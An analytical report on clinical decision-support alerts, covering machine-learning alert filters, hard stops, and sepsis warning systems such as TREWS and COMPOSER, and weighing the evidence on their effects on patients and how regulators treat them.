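To build a machine-learning filter, developers go through a log of past alerts and record whether the clinician overrode each one, along with features such as the drug, the dose, the patient's age and the clinician's specialty. They train a model to predict overrides from those features, and the system hides any new alert that the clinician would probably dismiss. The Gunma paper cites research in which machine learning cut the number of alerts by 54.1%. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With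 Clinical Decision Support*, a review, describes a model by Lee and colleagues that predicted overrides with 91% to 96% accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter's value. If clinicians override 94% of alerts, a filter that hides every alert predicts their behaviour with 94% accuracy, but it also hides the 6% they don't override.

The more serious flaw is that the filter learns from what clinicians did, including their mistakes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts, of which 100 deserve action. Tired clinicians act on 60 of those and override the other 940 alerts, including 40 that deserved action. A filter that predicts their choices perfectly would cut the override rate from 94% to zero, but it would hide those 40 alerts along with the rest. Without the filter, a clinician on a better day might have noticed one of them, or a pharmacist reviewing overrides might have caught it. Retraining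 the filter on later data won't correct the mistake, because clinicians can't respond to alerts they never see.

A filter trained on clinicians' dismissals learns to hide more of the important alerts when the clinicians are more fatigued. For example, both dismissals of the overdose warning at UCSF would count as evidence that such warnings are unnecessary.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) notes that developers have modelled override behaviour to suppress alerts or audit overrides, and proposes training clinical AI on overrides as a record of clinicians' preferences. This could capture useful knowledge when a clinician had a reason for the override. But developers would still need a way to separate those overrides from reflexive ones, and the reasons clinicians enter often don't help, as the nonsense entries in Riyadh showed.

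Experts can judge past alerts to provide training data for a filter, but this takes many hours of chart review. Filters can also use facts about the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of drugs a patient has tolerated to find false allergy alerts. If a patient's chart lists an opioid allergy but the patient has since taken morphine safely, the allergy alert is probably unnecessary, regardless of how clinicians responded to earlier ones.

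The review *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes a prototype called HELIOT that also reads free-text descriptions of past reactions. It had better precision and recall than conventional rules in a test on synthetic patients, whose records are probably tidier than real ones. The review also discusses letting such software correct the allergy list. That would prevent false alerts caused by errors in the list, but a wrong correction would remove the warning for every clinician who later treats the patient.

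Another approach is for software to learn what doctors normally prescribe for similar patients and flag orders that differ sharply. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) found that 25% of the alerts for weak outliers were correct, rising to 66% for stronger ones, so a hospital could interrupt clinicians only for the stronger ones. The paper compares these rates favourably with those of ordinary drug alerts, but it assumes that override rates are close to false alert rates. That assumption makes ordinary alerts look less accurate than they are, because reviewers often find that the clinician was wrong to override. The method would also miss errors that are common in the hospital, because those orders wouldn't look unusual.

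Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a commercial system of this kind, MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescribing. The last figure is almost certainly a rate per alert. If it were a total, each new alert would have changed prescriptions about 800 times as often as an old one, which is possible only if fewer than one in 800 old alerts had any effect. If it is a rate, the new alerts led to only about 8% as many changes in total as the old ones. Some of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but the published ratios don't show how many.

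The evidence for filters remains thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that ranking, requiring a reason for overrides, and machine-learning suppression have each been shown feasible only at single sites. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied machine-learning alerts prospectively but without a comparison group, and at least one author is affiliated with a technology company.

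### Alerts that are hard to dismiss

Hospitals can also keep an alert but make it harder to override. A hard stop blocks an order until the clinician cancels it or gets permission to continue. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, of an almost complete hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. It applied to prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

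Nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners took part, starting in August 2006. In one group, a pop-up blocked the second drug. To get past it, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had before the trial, and the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

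The researchers counted a response as correct if the clinician did not re-enter the order within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

The hard stop also delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients for whom it appeared. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive a preventive course of it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The hospitals' ethics board, which had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group, stopped the trial early because of these four patients. Reviewers found no infection or clot that the delays had caused.

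The trial can't show whether the hard stop did more good than harm, because nobody reviewed how many patients bled after taking both drugs. Its measure of success is also misleading, because a doctor who saw the pop-up and gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed would have counted as responding correctly. Hard stops make most sense for orders that are almost never right, such as a dose far above any safe limit, and are riskier for combinations that some patients need. Clinicians may also get past them, as the Hokkaido doctors did when they overrode two-thirds of the alerts by phoning for a password.

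The kidney-injury trial tested whether a more noticeable warning would improve patients' outcomes. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, causes no symptoms, and clinicians often miss it. Wilson and colleagues randomised 6,030 inpatients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island between March 2018 and December 2019. For half the patients, a pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the chart and kept returning until that clinician agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis.

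Clinicians responded to the alert, recording kidney injury in 70% of the patients with alerts and 63% of the others, and ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. But patients with alerts did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them and 20.9% of the others had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. The alert gave no advice specific to the patient, and kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. Recognizing it earlier may therefore not have given doctors anything useful to do.

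Death rates differed between types of hospital. The counts for teaching hospitals are the totals minus the published figures for non-teaching hospitals.

| | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |
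| All six | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | – |

Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation for the higher death rate at the non-teaching hospitals, since the p-value was 0.003. The death rate without alerts also matched the rate at those hospitals two years before the trial, so deaths in the comparison group were not unusually low. But they had planned to compare individual hospitals and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, which makes the p-value less convincing. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced the relative risk to 1.58. With only two non-teaching hospitals, any other feature they shared could also be responsible.

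The researchers could not find a mechanism. Extra fluids, exposure to medicines, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care or pushed them to do something unnecessary. They describe the finding about deaths as a hypothesis to test. The trial had enrolled patients without asking for consent, on the assumption that an informational alert carried minimal risk. Hospitals should now be less confident of that assumption.

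### What to track besides the override rate

Each measure of an alert can mislead in a different way, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers monitor several instead of relying on the override rate alone. Another measure is task completion, which Douthit, Musser and colleagues (2020) used in *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* to compare an alert over the 19 weeks before and after a change in its format.

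| Measure | What the hospital would count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Alerts per clinician, by role and ward | An average can hide a few people who receive most of them |
| Actionability | Share of alerts, accepted and overridden, that deserved a response | It depends on the reviewers' criteria |
| Response time | Seconds before the clinician answers | A fast answer can come from skill or from not reading |
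| Override reasons | Reasons given, and whether the chart supports them | Clinicians may pick whatever closes the box |
| Task completion | Whether the recommended test or treatment followed | It might have happened without the alert |
| Later safety | Harm after an override, or after the hospital removed an alert | Serious events are rare, so this takes a long time |

Interpreting alert data also requires talking to the people who work with the alerts. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of an alert about patients not in the right type of infection isolation rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in the software. Interviews showed that the rise roughly coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at the clinic. A manager who saw only the dashboard might have attributed the rise to alert fatigue.

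A hospital that uses a filter should also log the alerts it hides and have a pharmacist check a random sample. In the example of 1,000 alerts, 40 of the 940 hidden ones deserved action, so a sample of 100 would contain about four. The hospital's override rate would be zero despite these wrongly hidden alerts.

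## Who checks a sepsis warning, and what happened to patients

Most sepsis warnings are false at any threshold a hospital is likely to choose, so someone has to check them. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals that use the second Epic model to build a workflow for handling false positives. Who checks the warnings varies by hospital. The treating clinician does it at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, and the bedside nurse does it at two San Diego emergency departments. At Duke University Hospital, a nurse reviews the warnings and telephones the physician. A trial in Cleveland sent them to a physician and a pharmacist together. Some hospitals skip the first check and let the software call an emergency team to the bedside.

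The table compares these arrangements. The daily volumes for Johns Hopkins and San Diego are calculated from published totals.

| Programme | Who receives the warning | What that person does | Volume | Evidence about patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | Treating clinician, through an icon in the patient list | Confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it | About 13 patients a day per hospital | Deaths compared by how soon clinicians confirmed the alert |
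| COMPOSER, San Diego | Bedside nurse, through a pop-up | Picks an answer, and may message the doctor | About 8 alerts a day across two departments | Deaths before and after the launch |
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | A nurse assigned to review warnings | Checks the chart and phones the physician | 14 patients a day meeting sepsis criteria and 7 at high risk | Treatment measures only |
| Epic model version 1, Cleveland | Physician and pharmacist | Both act on the same warning | Small trial | Randomised comparison of days alive and out of hospital |
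| Automatic calls from the Epic Deterioration Index | Rapid response team | Goes to the patient | More calls than before | Fewer deaths, without randomisation |

### The treating clinician decides

Suchi Saria's research group at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model that uses vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. Unlike the first Epic model, it does not use antibiotic orders, so a doctor's decision to treat cannot directly raise the score.

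When the model flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list without interrupting their work. Clicking it opens a page that lists the measurements behind the score and stars the most important ones. The clinician then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. Treatment orders are on the same page. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on if the patient seems confused or shows signs of a new infection.

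Over two years, the model flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters at the five hospitals. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of these alerts, 53% of them within one hour and 73% within three. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the patients they evaluated.

These response rates are very high. Henry and colleagues report that with most such systems, either users respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports a 13% response rate for Epic's sepsis alerts at one major health system in 2023. The definitions of a response probably differ, but not by enough to explain a gap between 13% and 89%.

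The researchers later used an automated review of the records to classify each encounter in the five-hospital data as sepsis or not, so the data can also be used to measure what the clinicians' check added.

| | Flagged by TREWS | Flagged, then confirmed by a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 31,591 | 10,644 |
| Later classified as sepsis | 8,033 | 5,388 |
| Share that were sepsis | 25% | 51% |
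| Share of all 9,805 sepsis cases | 82% | 55% |

Clinicians' checks doubled the share of warnings that were correct, but clinicians did not confirm a third of the true cases the model had found. They probably missed fewer cases than this suggests. TREWS has clinicians judge whether the patient has sepsis at that moment, so they could correctly dismiss an alert for someone who became septic later. Some clinicians also started treatment without recording an answer, and the automated review can be wrong.

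Some of the dismissals look like mistakes, though. The researchers examined 2,463 alerts that clinicians had answered within three hours, all for septic patients who had not yet been prescribed antibiotics and who later needed at least four days of them (or took them until they died or left the hospital). Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked typical sepsis symptoms, was very ill in other ways, or was younger. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and overnight, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

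Clinicians were also less likely to answer a TREWS alert within three hours if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours. This looks like the overload that Ancker and colleagues found with reminders, although staff on a busy unit may also have had less time for everything else. Clinicians who had recently answered another TREWS alert were about 22% more likely to answer a new one in time. Desensitisation would have the opposite effect, but this may only mean that some clinicians like the tool and keep using it.

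### Why clinicians were willing to use TREWS

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital where TREWS had replaced a pop-up alert based on SIRS criteria and signs of organ dysfunction. All 20 preferred TREWS. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it prompted her to reorder a lactate test whenever she opened the chart, even after she had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

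Few of the clinicians understood how the new model worked, and some wrongly assumed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old one had. This did not bother them much, and they learned what the model was good at by watching how it performed with different patients. They also relied on colleagues' recommendations and published tests, and valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alert's sensitivity. The starred measurements seem to have mattered less than the developers might have hoped, because clinicians rarely had time to explore that part of the page.

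Clinicians wanted to check alerts at the bedside. They told the developers that they could not act on a warning with no visible signs to support it, so at this hospital TREWS waited for an indication of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. The delay makes each warning more credible and easier to verify, but it shortens the lead time, which is the main reason for using a prediction model. The delay probably also explains part of the high response rate.

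Most of the clinicians interviewed described TREWS as supporting their judgement, and some called it a "second pair of eyes". Several worried that colleagues would come to rely on it and stop assessing patients themselves, and one said he had already seen this happen with other tools. The interviews can't show how common this was, and they probably give a favourable picture, because the researchers interviewed only clinicians who had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk. Saria, one of the researchers, founded Bayesian Health, and she and the university are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with the company.

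### Did TREWS cut deaths by nearly 20%?

HealthDay (2026) reported in May that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared TREWS, and relayed Johns Hopkins's claim that the tool had reduced deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. The same figure had circulated since 2022, when Adams and colleagues published a study of patient outcomes at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Scientific American described that study as a trial covering more than 760,000 encounters, over 17,000 with sepsis, and the 2026 commentary also calls it a trial.

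In their observational study, Adams and colleagues mainly compared patients with sepsis whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients with sepsis whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. They did not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. Libnanews' *At the hospital, an AI alert is not enough to detect sepsis* reports that the adjusted hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, and correctly calls this an association. That gap is nearly 20% of a death rate of about 17%, which is probably where the claim comes from.

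A clinician who confirms an alert quickly has recognised sepsis quickly, which is much easier in some patients than in others. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 septic patients have obvious sepsis and a 12% risk of dying, while the other 400 have a confusing illness and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Suppose also that confirming the alert does not affect survival.

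| | Obvious sepsis | Confusing illness | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed promptly | 480 | 160 | 90 of 640 | 14.0% |
| Alert not confirmed promptly | 120 | 240 | 62 of 360 | 17.3% |

In this example, which uses numbers invented to match the published gap, mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower (19% in relative terms) among patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed, even though the alert did nothing. A difference of this size can therefore arise without a large imbalance between the groups.

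Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, which would remove this effect if the records captured everything that makes sepsis hard to recognize, but they probably don't. The doctor sees the patient and hears the history, and a score built from laboratory values and diagnosis codes misses much of that. Clinicians dismissed more alerts for patients with atypical symptoms or severe illness, which suggests that the imbalance was real. Other differences could work in the opposite direction. Clinicians also dismissed more alerts for younger patients, who are less likely to die, and patients without symptoms may be less ill.

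The best argument that TREWS helped patients is that treatment came sooner. In the five-hospital data, septic patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered 1.85 hours earlier than the rest, after adjustment. But a doctor who has just declared that a patient has sepsis will nearly always order antibiotics, with or without a computer, so this difference has the same problem as the difference in deaths. TREWS may well have saved some lives by drawing attention to patients sooner, but the comparison can't show how many.

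Even if prompt confirmation accounted for the whole 3.3-point difference, TREWS would not have cut sepsis deaths by nearly 20% overall, because an alert can only speed up treatment that nobody has started. Of the 9,805 sepsis cases in the two-year data, 3,775 (39%) had an alert before any antibiotic order and then received antibiotics within a day. If clinicians had gone from confirming none of those alerts promptly to confirming all of them promptly, the death rate across all sepsis cases would have fallen by about 1.3 points.

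HealthDay also reports lower death rates at hospitals that adopted the tool later, including the Cleveland Clinic, but its source is a Johns Hopkins news release.

### The bedside nurse

At the University of California, San Diego, a model called COMPOSER sends its warnings to nurses, as a pop-up that appears only when someone opens the patient's chart. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, explain that an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and may not open a given chart for a while. Nurses open charts often, so the pop-up reaches them sooner.

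COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. If the score crosses the threshold, the nurse who opens the chart sees a pop-up listing the main factors behind it. The nurse can answer "no infection suspected", "sepsis treatment/workup in progress" or "will notify MD immediately", and can message the doctor from the same window after choosing the last answer. The first answer stops the pop-up for 8 hours and the other two stop it for 12. The pop-up doesn't appear if staff have already started the hospital's standard set of sepsis treatments, which should prevent many of the redundant alerts that the Michigan researchers found with the first Epic model.

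COMPOSER can also withhold a score. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model recognises patients unlike those it learned from, whether because of a data error, missing results or a real change in the patient population. It uses conformal prediction, a technique that measures how unusual a new case is compared with a set of known cases and rejects it if it is more unusual than nearly all of them. For example, a heart rate typed as 800 instead of 80 should make a record look very unusual, and COMPOSER would label it "indeterminate" instead of treating the number as a sign of sepsis.

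Boussina and colleagues cite earlier tests in which this cut false alarms by 75%. The nurse sees a pop-up only for scores above the threshold, so an indeterminate result presumably produces no warning. That is right when the cause is a typing error, but it leaves a patient with a rare disease and early sepsis without the software's help in a case where a clinician might also struggle. A hospital could tell the nurse when a result is indeterminate, so that she doesn't take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

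Nurses answered about 94% of the pop-ups and chose to notify the doctor in over half of them. The response rate stayed steady over the five months of the study. But the two departments together had only 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so a typical nurse saw about eight over that time, while the primary care clinicians in New York received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Eight alerts are too few to show whether nurses would respond less with more exposure, though keeping the number that low is an achievement.

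### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. With these numbers of patients, chance alone could easily produce that raw difference of 0.8 percentage points.

The reported benefit is larger because the researchers compared the 9.5% death rate with the rate they expected without COMPOSER. Their statistical model predicted 11.4% (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%), based on earlier trends, the season, the number of emergency patients, COVID-19 infections and how ill patients were. The difference of 1.9 percentage points is equivalent to 22 deaths avoided.

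A predicted death rate above the earlier average is reasonable, because the study period ran from December to April and sepsis is deadlier in winter. But the statistical model had data from only two earlier winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. If it predicted too many deaths, the benefit shrinks or disappears. The death rate also fell significantly only at the safety-net hospital, not at the specialist referral hospital, which used the same sepsis prediction model and workflow.

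The published totals raise another question.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients per day | 7.2 | 7.9 |
| In-hospital death rate | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Deaths among septic patients per day | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The number of sepsis deaths per day did not change. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell because about 11% more patients a day counted as septic. A busy winter could explain the increase in patients, in which case the lower death rate may be a real improvement. But the study's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and the alert encouraged staff to order both. The extra patients may therefore have been milder cases, as can happen whenever a hospital introduces a sepsis alert. Patients' SOFA scores and lactate levels were about the same in both periods, which is some evidence that the extra cases were not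 milder.

The pop-ups alone also seem unlikely to have prevented 22 deaths. At 235 a month, there were about 1,120. Earlier tests at the same threshold had found a PPV of 20%, so roughly 225 would have been for septic patients. At the expected death rate of 11.4%, about 26 of those patients would have died without the alert, so it would have had to save nearly all of them.

The PPV may have been higher in practice, since physicians reviewed the alerts during a silent trial and the team adjusted the algorithm. Patients with alerts may also have been sicker than average. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile unless the alert was much more accurate than in the earlier tests, or the launch improved care for patients who never triggered it. Boussina and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation, that the programme made staff more aware of sepsis in general. They had trained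 the nurses and surveyed them about their needs in the months before the launch. If greater awareness caused the improvement, a training campaign might have achieved as much without any software, and the benefit might fade.

Their data on antibiotics show the same selection problem as TREWS. Antibiotics came about 20 hours earlier when a nurse answered that she would notify the doctor than when she closed the chart without answering. They also came about 13 hours earlier when she answered "no infection suspected" (borderline, p = 0.052), an answer that can't have sped them up. More likely, nurses tend to leave the box unanswered for different kinds of patients or on different kinds of shifts.

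The rise in compliance with sepsis treatment standards is more convincing. Compliance went from 48.3% to 53.4%, against an expected 48.4%, and improved at both hospitals. The alert was meant to prompt these steps, and a change in who counts as septic seems less likely to account for all of the increase.

### A nurse who reviews the warnings

At Duke, a nurse reviews the emergency patients that the Sepsis Watch software flags and phones the treating physician about those who seem to need attention. The software updates each patient's risk every hour and checks every five minutes whether anyone meets the criteria for sepsis. In a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

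If each of those 21 patients took ten minutes to review, including any phone call, the work would total three and a half hours a day. A hospital could fit that into an existing job, but the warnings would come at all hours, so somebody would always have to be available. Five nurses sharing the work would each review about 1,500 patients a year, while a San Diego nurse sees about 20 alerts a year.

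Having dedicated reviewers screen the warnings concentrates the work on people who have agreed to do it. The warnings don't interrupt a reviewer in the middle of another task, and after a few hundred cases she should have a good idea of which ones are real. Physicians hear only about patients the reviewer has judged worth a call. But if the reviewer becomes tired or cynical, every patient in the department loses the benefit of the model, and physicians can't compensate because they never see the original warnings.

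Part of the work isn't logged. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the Duke programme, found that nurses had to learn when to call a busy physician and how to raise a warning without seeming to question the judgement of someone with more authority. A hospital that copied only the software would have to develop these skills again. In another study of Sepsis Watch, Sandhu (2020) noted that little was known about how to bring machine learning models into routine care.

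Duke's model itself seems to transfer well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system, and found an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.96. The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages the share of correct alerts over all possible thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so most warnings would still be false and Summa would still need someone to sort them. Because the study used past records, it can't show how Summa's nurses and physicians would work with the alerts.

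There is little evidence about how Sepsis Watch affected patients. Boussina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported patient outcomes for it. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits the programme with better compliance with treatment standards, but its figures (62% for antibiotics within three hours and 90% for blood cultures) are from before the launch.

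Another hospital's experience suggests that changing who receives an alert can speed up diagnosis. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital that first sent its alerts to a telephone service and later to nurses' mobile phones. The time from a patient's arrival to diagnosis fell after each change. Deaths also fell over the last three years, but the hospital improved other parts of its sepsis care during that time.

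### Calling a team automatically

A nurse who receives a warning still has to decide whether to interrupt a doctor. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to a ward patient who is getting worse. Some of these hospitals let the software call the team automatically, which removes that decision.

The most recent evidence is about the Epic Deterioration Index, which is not specific to sepsis. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a system that used the index to activate the rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with more activations and fewer inpatient deaths. The index is a better candidate for triggering these calls than the first sepsis model, which did much worse in outside tests.

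Older studies of simpler systems suggest the same. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital before and after software began sending abnormal vital signs straight to the team.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,139 | 2,263 |
| Notifications to the team | 405 | 524 |
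| Deaths | 173 (8.1%) | 147 (6.5%) |

The notifications led to more treatment with fluids, antibiotics and drugs that open the airways, so they could plausibly have improved survival. But the fall in deaths is suspiciously large. At the earlier death rate, about 183 of the later patients would have died. There were 36 fewer deaths than that, after only 119 extra notifications. Saving one life for every three or four extra notifications would make this one of the most effective measures in hospital medicine. Some of the fall is probably due to chance or to other changes on the wards.

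Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, report a similar change at a hospital in Riyadh. Ward nurses had measured vital signs, calculated a warning score by hand and called the team themselves. After a wireless network took over these steps, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days, and patients went home sooner. Deaths are a safer measure than resuscitations, which can also fall because more patients have orders not to attempt them. In the British study, such orders rose from 99 to 135.

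Automatic calls still produce false alarms, but a whole team checks them at the bedside instead of one nurse checking them on a screen. A visit by critical care staff takes more time than a glance at a pop-up, and while they examine a stable patient they are not available to others. The approach therefore makes most sense when the threshold is high, so that a larger share of the warnings are right, and when the hospital has enough staff for the extra visits. It helps with alert fatigue because no one person can dismiss the warning unread, though a team that answers too many false calls could still start arriving late.

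### Randomised trials

Most studies in this field compare periods before and after a launch. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care, found that only three measured patient outcomes or treatment. Two were the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, and the third was a trial in Thailand that randomised clusters within a single hospital.

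In the Thai trial, 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with standard care. By three hours, the gap was 5.5 percentage points. The review found significant benefits to patients in only two of the three studies, and since the TREWS and COMPOSER studies both reported fewer deaths, the Thai trial was apparently the one that found none. In the kidney-injury trial, too, the alert changed what clinicians did but patients did no better. A single-hospital trial the size of the Thai one would often miss a modest effect on deaths, so its result doesn't rule one out.

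The Cleveland trial tested version 1 of the Epic model, with the warning going to a physician and a pharmacist. The pharmacist can prepare the right antibiotic while the physician examines the patient, so the arrangement addresses delays in treatment as well as delays in noticing sepsis. According to Boussina and colleagues, patients in the group with the Epic score had more days alive and out of hospital in the 28 days that followed. A patient who goes home after 8 days and stays well scores 20, while one who dies in hospital scores 0. Shorter stays can therefore improve the average even if deaths don't fall.

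This trial found a benefit even though the model performed poorly in most outside tests. The workflow may matter more than the model's accuracy, because a modestly accurate alert can still help if a pharmacist and a physician act on it together. The benefit could also be due to chance, because the trial was small and took place at one centre. Boussina and colleagues point out that nobody has reproduced the result elsewhere. Version 1's accuracy also varied between hospitals, so it may have worked better in Cleveland than in Michigan.

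Boussina and colleagues also describe a trial of another machine-learning alert in 142 hospital patients, which found fewer deaths and shorter stays. With about 70 patients in each group, a few more or fewer deaths would have changed the conclusion.

In a much larger trial on hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, Yaseen Arabi's team introduced electronic sepsis screening ward by ward, in random order. They reported in 2024 that fewer patients died in hospital on wards with screening. The alert used qSOFA, not machine learning. This is stronger evidence than the TREWS or COMPOSER study because the start dates were randomized and the analysis could compare wards with and without screening at the same time. It suggests that getting someone to look at the patient can save lives even when the warning comes from a crude rule. It can't show whether a sophisticated model would do better, or whether hospitals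 that already screen by hand would gain as much.

Other score-based alerts have made little difference. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* describes a Thai hospital that began using an early warning score to trigger its sepsis alert. The typical wait for antibiotics was 45 minutes with the score and 50 minutes under the Sepsis-3 criteria. Neither that difference nor the change in deaths within 28 days was significant, but the share of patients treated within an hour rose from 61.4% to 79.5%. Both results can be true because many patients had been waiting slightly more than an hour, and small improvements moved them under the limit. The one-hour figure alone would have made the alert look successful. With 303 patients in one group and 176 in the other, the study was too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

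### Features that recur where patients did better

Among the machine-learning systems, TREWS and COMPOSER have the best reported outcomes. Each clinician saw few alerts. The 1,965 clinicians who used TREWS entered about 14 evaluations each over two years, and the San Diego nurses who used COMPOSER received fewer than two alerts a month. Both systems prompted staff for a judgement about the patient and put the next step, an order or a message, in the same place. They also withheld warnings that staff would have found useless. TREWS sent an alert only after signs appeared that clinicians could verify, and COMPOSER sent none for unfamiliar cases or patients already receiving treatment.

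Both health systems also prepared unusually thoroughly. Johns Hopkins ran TREWS in the background, found clinicians at each hospital to champion it, and started with a subset of users. Its technical team then followed each unit's responses through weekly emails. San Diego began exploring its project two or three years before the launch and checks the model's accuracy every two weeks. Few hospitals have a team that will keep adjusting an alert for years, though any could copy the three-button pop-up.

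It is hard to tell whether these features made the difference, because hospitals adopt them together. No study has kept the model the same and changed only who receives the warning, or how many each person gets. The 2026 commentary contrasts the Epic model with TREWS and identifies the clinicians' role in designing TREWS as a major reason for its better results, although it acknowledges that the two also differ in training data, setting and institutional support. San Diego comes closest to a test, by accident, and the result is discouraging because deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, though both had the same features.

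The studies are also subject to selection bias. The teams that built TREWS and COMPOSER evaluated the systems themselves, at hospitals with a strong interest in sepsis. A hospital where an alert failed and staff stopped answering it is less likely to publish a careful account, so the features reported in successful cases may be just as common in failed ones.

It is unclear how the warnings affected patients without sepsis. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure unnecessary antibiotics or the cost of treating these patients. San Diego nurses told doctors about roughly 55% of the 1,120 alerts, or some 620. If 20% of the alerts were correct, at least about 390 of those messages concerned patients without sepsis, even if the nurses passed on every correct alert. Some of those patients may have had another infection that needed antibiotics, and the doctors may have correctly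 reassured the rest, but the researchers did not follow them.

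## What rules and hospital policies ask of human reviewers

Regulators count on clinicians to catch the errors of decision support software. In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves. Sepsis alerts don't qualify for that exemption, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers them too urgent for such a check. But when FDA cleared TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool, in April 2026, it relied on clinicians to weigh each flag against other evidence. FDA worries mainly that clinicians will trust software too much, but research on alerts mostly shows clinicians dismissing them.

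### Which alerts count as medical devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
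2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as test results in the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

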